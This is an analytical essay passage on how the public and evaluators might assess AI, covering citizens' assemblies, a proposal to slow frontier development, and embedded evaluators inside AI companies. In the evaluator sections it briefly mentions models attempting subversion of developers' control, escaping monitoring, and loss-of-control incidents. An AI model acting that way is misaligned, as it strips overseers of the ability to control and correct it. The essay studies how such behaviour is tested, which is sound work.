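In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days considering what their country should do about AI. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who filled in a questionnaire, 177 were interested and free on all four days. The organisers drew the 40 by lottery, adjusting each volunteer's chances so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics. Of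 the volunteers, 49 percent had been to university, compared with 38 percent of the final group.

The participants heard from experts and two members of the national parliament, reduced eight groups of issues to five, and settled on 20 proposals. These included:

- a federal office for AI and new technologies;
- an independent body to audit ethical compliance;
- a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses;
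- a label for work made by human beings.

They also asked that everyone remain free to choose whether to use AI. A test of a model would not have covered most of these subjects, so the assembly broadened the discussion.

The assembly did less to open up the assessment. The published list gives the agreed wording of each proposal, without the arguments against it or the conditions in which it would make sense. In the survey beforehand, half of the respondents doubted that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, 14 percent expected it to, and a third were uncertain. The assembly could have shown policymakers which evidence to watch for by advising a levy if AI destroys more jobs than it creates, and only help with retraining if it does not.

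The organiser also had a stake in AI. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva. One of the Center's professors gave the opening lecture, and one of the assembly's proposals is for lasting public funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. Participants rated the Center's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could not easily have noticed if a point of view was missing. On average they left with a more favourable opinion of AI, though this may only be because they had learned more about it.

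No public authority had promised to answer the Swiss proposals, and none seems to have promised to answer those from a one-day event in Edinburgh in spring 2026, where 99 people discussed skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. The event led to recommendations for the Scottish and British governments, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

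Ireland may offer a better chance of influence. Between September and December 2024, a patients' organisation there convened a 24-person jury on AI in healthcare, which called for strong legislation (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). A parliamentary committee on AI then recommended a national citizens' assembly, one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*). It repeated the recommendation in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A government assembly would have an official client, and Irish governments have held referendums after earlier assemblies, including one on abortion.

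Few people have campaigned for citizens to have the final word. A British petition for a national assembly on AI, whose recommendations the government would have to enact, closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. The number of signatures on a single petition reflects publicity more than public opinion, however, and 70 percent of the Swiss respondents wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly.

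The campaign group Connected by Data has proposed connecting citizens to bodies that already advise governments. According to The Living Library, it set out five ways to run citizens' assemblies on AI, including one in which citizens review AI summits and scientific reports. An assembly could, for example, read the International AI Safety Report and tell governments which gaps in the evidence worry people most. The citizens would not need to repeat the experts' work, and governments would already have a reason to read the report.

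### Looking beyond the model

Scholars have also proposed widening what professional evaluators study. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues distinguish an AI agent's capabilities, its interactions with people, and its effects on institutions. A result at one level may not hold at the next. They cite a METR trial in which programmers took longer to finish their work with AI tools, although people had expected the tools to save time. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this delay. The tools have improved since the trial.

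For the city that wants to shorten the wait for mental health care, an evaluator would first check how a chatbot answers someone in distress. She would then study whether people who use it get better or stop looking for a counsellor, and finally whether the health service hires fewer counsellors because the chatbot seems to be meeting demand. The last two studies take longer and need the city's cooperation, but they are much closer to what Brooks's 1969 panel meant by assessing a technology.

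Evaluators also have to decide which options to consider. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three ways of thinking about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects AI to destroy humanity unless people change course. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sees technology as the source of economic growth and moral progress. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) sees technology as a contest over power, and argues that deciding not to build something can be valid and even necessary.

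Some of these differences concern facts, such as how likely extinction is. Others concern what a good outcome would be, and Stirling calls this kind of disagreement ambiguity. An assessor who invited only the first two could consider whether AI will save or destroy the world without ever asking whether a particular town needs it. Including DAIR's view would add the option of not building the AI, which system cards rarely list.

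In constructive TA, developers could turn such views into design requirements. If they did this with the Swiss participants' wish for a free choice, a company selling an AI system to hospitals would have to include a way for patients to reach a person. Adding this costs little at the start but much more once a hospital has closed its telephone desk. IAIA reports that assessors are adapting their methods to fast-moving technologies such as AI, but that private companies and investors have complicated an approach that governments used to lead. A ministry, for example, can require a telephone desk only if it is the customer or the regulator.

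### Should companies slow down?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies improve their most advanced models more slowly. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

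This is a single recommendation, and whether to accept it depends on at least three assumptions.

People disagree about how soon dangerous systems will arrive. In November METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from a simple extrapolation that AI might be less than a year from fully improving itself. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Others, looking only at publicly released models, could argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of Chen's co-authors, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025)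 that AI would transform society over decades.

Within METR's range alone, an ability that was three years away at the old pace could take anywhere from one year, at 3 times that pace, to about two years and four months, at 1.3 times.

**What rivals will do.** Amodei (2026) rejected a complete pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. thezvi, replying in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought America's lead over China was large enough to make this worry manageable. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

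Amodei thought that slowing AI development in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models a "gold mine" for safety research. However, a delay would also postpone any new medicines and economic growth that AI would bring.

Some invented figures show how the assumptions combine. Suppose a one-year slowdown would cut the chance of a disaster by *r* percentage points if rivals slowed too. If they carried on, a less careful developer might take the lead, which would raise the chance by *c* points. If *q* is the probability that rivals slow down, the slowdown reduces risk on average when

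*q* × *r* > (1 − *q*) × *c*, or equivalently when *q* > *c* / (*r* + *c*).

If *r* is 6 and *c* is 2, slowing down is safer when the chance that rivals follow is above 25 percent. If a year of research would cut the risk by only 1 point, that chance has to be above 67 percent. Someone who expects dangerous systems in 20 years will probably choose a low *r*, since today's models may have little in common with those of the 2040s.

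The calculation still leaves out the benefits that the slowdown would delay. With *r* at 6, *c* at 2 and an even chance that rivals follow, the slowdown reduces the risk by 2 points on average. Two people could agree on every figure and still have a disagreement that no forecaster can settle, because one would accept an extra 2-point risk to get new medicines a year earlier and the other would not.

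An assessor could therefore advise a government as follows:

| Advice | If dangerous systems are... | and rivals... | and delay... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present pace and continue testing | many years away | do not affect the choice | would teach researchers little |
| Slow down now, without waiting for others | a few years away | are too far behind to take the lead | would cut the risk enough to justify the wait |
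| Prepare to slow down, and do so together | a few years away | are close, but would accept checks | would cut the risk enough to justify the wait |
| Keep the pace, but spend more on safeguards | a few years away | are close and would refuse | would mainly help a less careful developer |
| Stop until developers can show that it is safe | a few years away | would all have to stop too | of a year or two would be too short |

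Amodei's position combines the second and third rows. He wants companies to act now, democratic governments to set common limits, and the United States to seek agreement with China while restricting its access to advanced chips. He rejects a complete pause, citing authoritarian rivals, AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, but it is hard to tell how much each reason matters. Thezvi asked him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, rivals are his decisive reason and a reliable treaty would change his mind. Otherwise, he would have to defend his other two reasons on their own.

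A promise to slow down that nobody can check does badly in almost every row. It would give the public false comfort if companies broke it, and a company that kept it could never be sure that its rivals had too. A government that has not chosen a row can still prepare by finding ways to inspect what developers do. This has drawbacks even if dangerous systems turn out to be decades away, but they are much smaller than those of a mistaken pause or race.

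### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's first step was to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and study both how it trains its models and the finished models. He compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, who are backed by a public authority, Anthropic's evaluators rely on an agreement with the company. Amodei asked governments to require other developers to give evaluators the same access.

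Apollo Research, one of the organisations now working inside OpenAI, had explained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why testing a model shortly before release was not enough. The first reason is that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. The second is that safety also depends on how staff monitor a model and respond to warnings, which outsiders cannot see by questioning the model.

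Anthropic began in October with METR, an outside evaluator. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them, but Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings.

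OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Transluce has only six weeks for its review, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. As thezvi points out, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, the task Amodei listed first when he described the job.

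Embedded evaluation resembles real-time TA in that outsiders work beside researchers while the work can still change. But Guston and Sarewitz also wanted their assessors to involve the public and consider a technology's wider effects. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the four questions are all about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developers' control:

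- whether training encourages it;
- whether tests can provoke it;
- whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models;
- whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

An evaluator could answer all four questions correctly without learning whether a hospital should buy the model, who would lose work because of it, or whether OpenAI should have used the computing power for something else. In real-time TA, considering those issues could lead researchers to choose a different project, whereas embedded evaluators can at most show that the chosen project is unsafe.

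The narrow scope is useful because evaluators can confirm or refute the claim that a model has not tried to escape monitoring, and engineers can act on the answer. Six people who also had to study employment and public opinion would probably do all of it badly. Rather than widen that team's task, a developer could admit a second team, including social scientists, and connect it to a citizens' panel that helped to choose its questions. The team could tell the panel which products were in development, and the panel could say which ones it wanted explained.

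Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture probably doesn't fill this gap, because Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt AI and so is poorly placed to recommend that they manage without it. Accenture does know how businesses and governments use AI, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) expresses the hope that embedded evaluators will give the public a better account of benefits as well as risks.

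### Speed

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Public deliberation is also slow compared with AI development. The Swiss assembly met in November and the EPFL AI Center published its report in February, by which time developers had released newer models. The participants thought AI might be moving too fast for politics.

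The best response to the speed of AI development is to ask the public about things that change slowly. AI systems' test scores go out of date within months, but people's views on whether they should be able to refuse a machine's decision probably do not. Conditional advice also stays useful longer than a single recommendation. If new evidence suggests that dangerous systems are closer than a government had assumed, officials can turn to the advice already written for that case without convening another panel.

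This works only for conditions that somebody foresaw. A panel that had considered chatbots might have said nothing useful about hundreds of agents attacking a company together, leaving officials to guess its views. Governments could keep a trained panel on call for such cases, although its members would gradually become more like experts. Amodei proposes slowing the technology instead, and lists time for public deliberation among the benefits. The extra time would help only if somebody used it to organise that deliberation.

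### Trade secrets and dangerous findings

Companies keep details of their models secret from competitors, and some of those details are relevant to risk. Before the agreement with METR, Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report that NDTV summarises.

Redaction can close down an assessment even when the company has no veto over its conclusions, as happened with METR's November study of Anthropic. According to thezvi, METR found no bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR stated that the public version omitted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. The bottleneck finding bears on how soon dangerous systems will arrive, the first assumption in the table above, and the public lacks the evidence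 needed to dispute it.

Evaluators can partly compensate for a removed passage by stating what it concerned, how strongly it affected their conclusion and whether they agreed with its removal. A second team with the same access could check their reasoning. Both measures require the public to trust specialists, though they spread that trust over more than one group.

Findings about weapons need stricter treatment, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen might help someone else make one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives possible use by malicious actors and commercial sensitivity as reasons for withholding information.

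These two reasons call for different rules. Few people would want the recipe published, and citizens don't need it to say how much risk they would accept. They need to know what level of skill the model replaces, how sure the evaluators are, and what would change the evaluators' minds. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold information when the public bears the risk. If a company decides which reason applies, it could label an embarrassing finding hazardous. An outside official with security clearance could settle disputes over which reason applies. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI's protocols have a section on dispute resolution, but a process the company designed for its own assessors is not the same as an independent referee.

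### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own outside evaluators, and an organisation that embarrasses one developer may worry about being invited again. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, though Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators.

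This dependence would be weaker if all large developers had to pay into a fund and a public body chose the evaluators. The scheme would differ from today's audits, which companies arrange themselves, and from OTA, which could study a technology without its maker's consent but had no staff inside the laboratories. Officials could still favour evaluators who supported government policy, but they would at least have different interests from the developers.

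Access also depends on the employees who talk to evaluators. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders. All three argued that the new terms would make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wanted. Whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss them, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

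Courts and regulators can get evidence without a company's permission. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but it usually starts after something has gone wrong.

### Participation as public relations

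A developer might involve evaluators and citizens mainly to look responsible. Alberto says some people read Amodei's essay as marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Since motives are hard to prove, and a company can improve its reputation by doing something useful, outsiders do better to ask what the participants can change.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may not amount to much if the findings carry little weight in decisions. The same is true of consulting citizens. A company that is serious about it could say in advance which decision a citizen panel will inform, let the panel add options, publish dissenting views, and explain in writing why it rejected any advice. Collective Constitutional AI would meet these standards only in part. A principle from the public reached a commercial model, but the options did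 not include leaving the model unbuilt.

Nobody has yet shown that a developer would give up a profitable model because a citizens' panel advised against it. Governments could give such advice legal force, but they would have to decide which country's citizens to ask. A panel in Lausanne or Dublin has no authority over a company in San Francisco, and the people most affected by a model may live somewhere without a panel.
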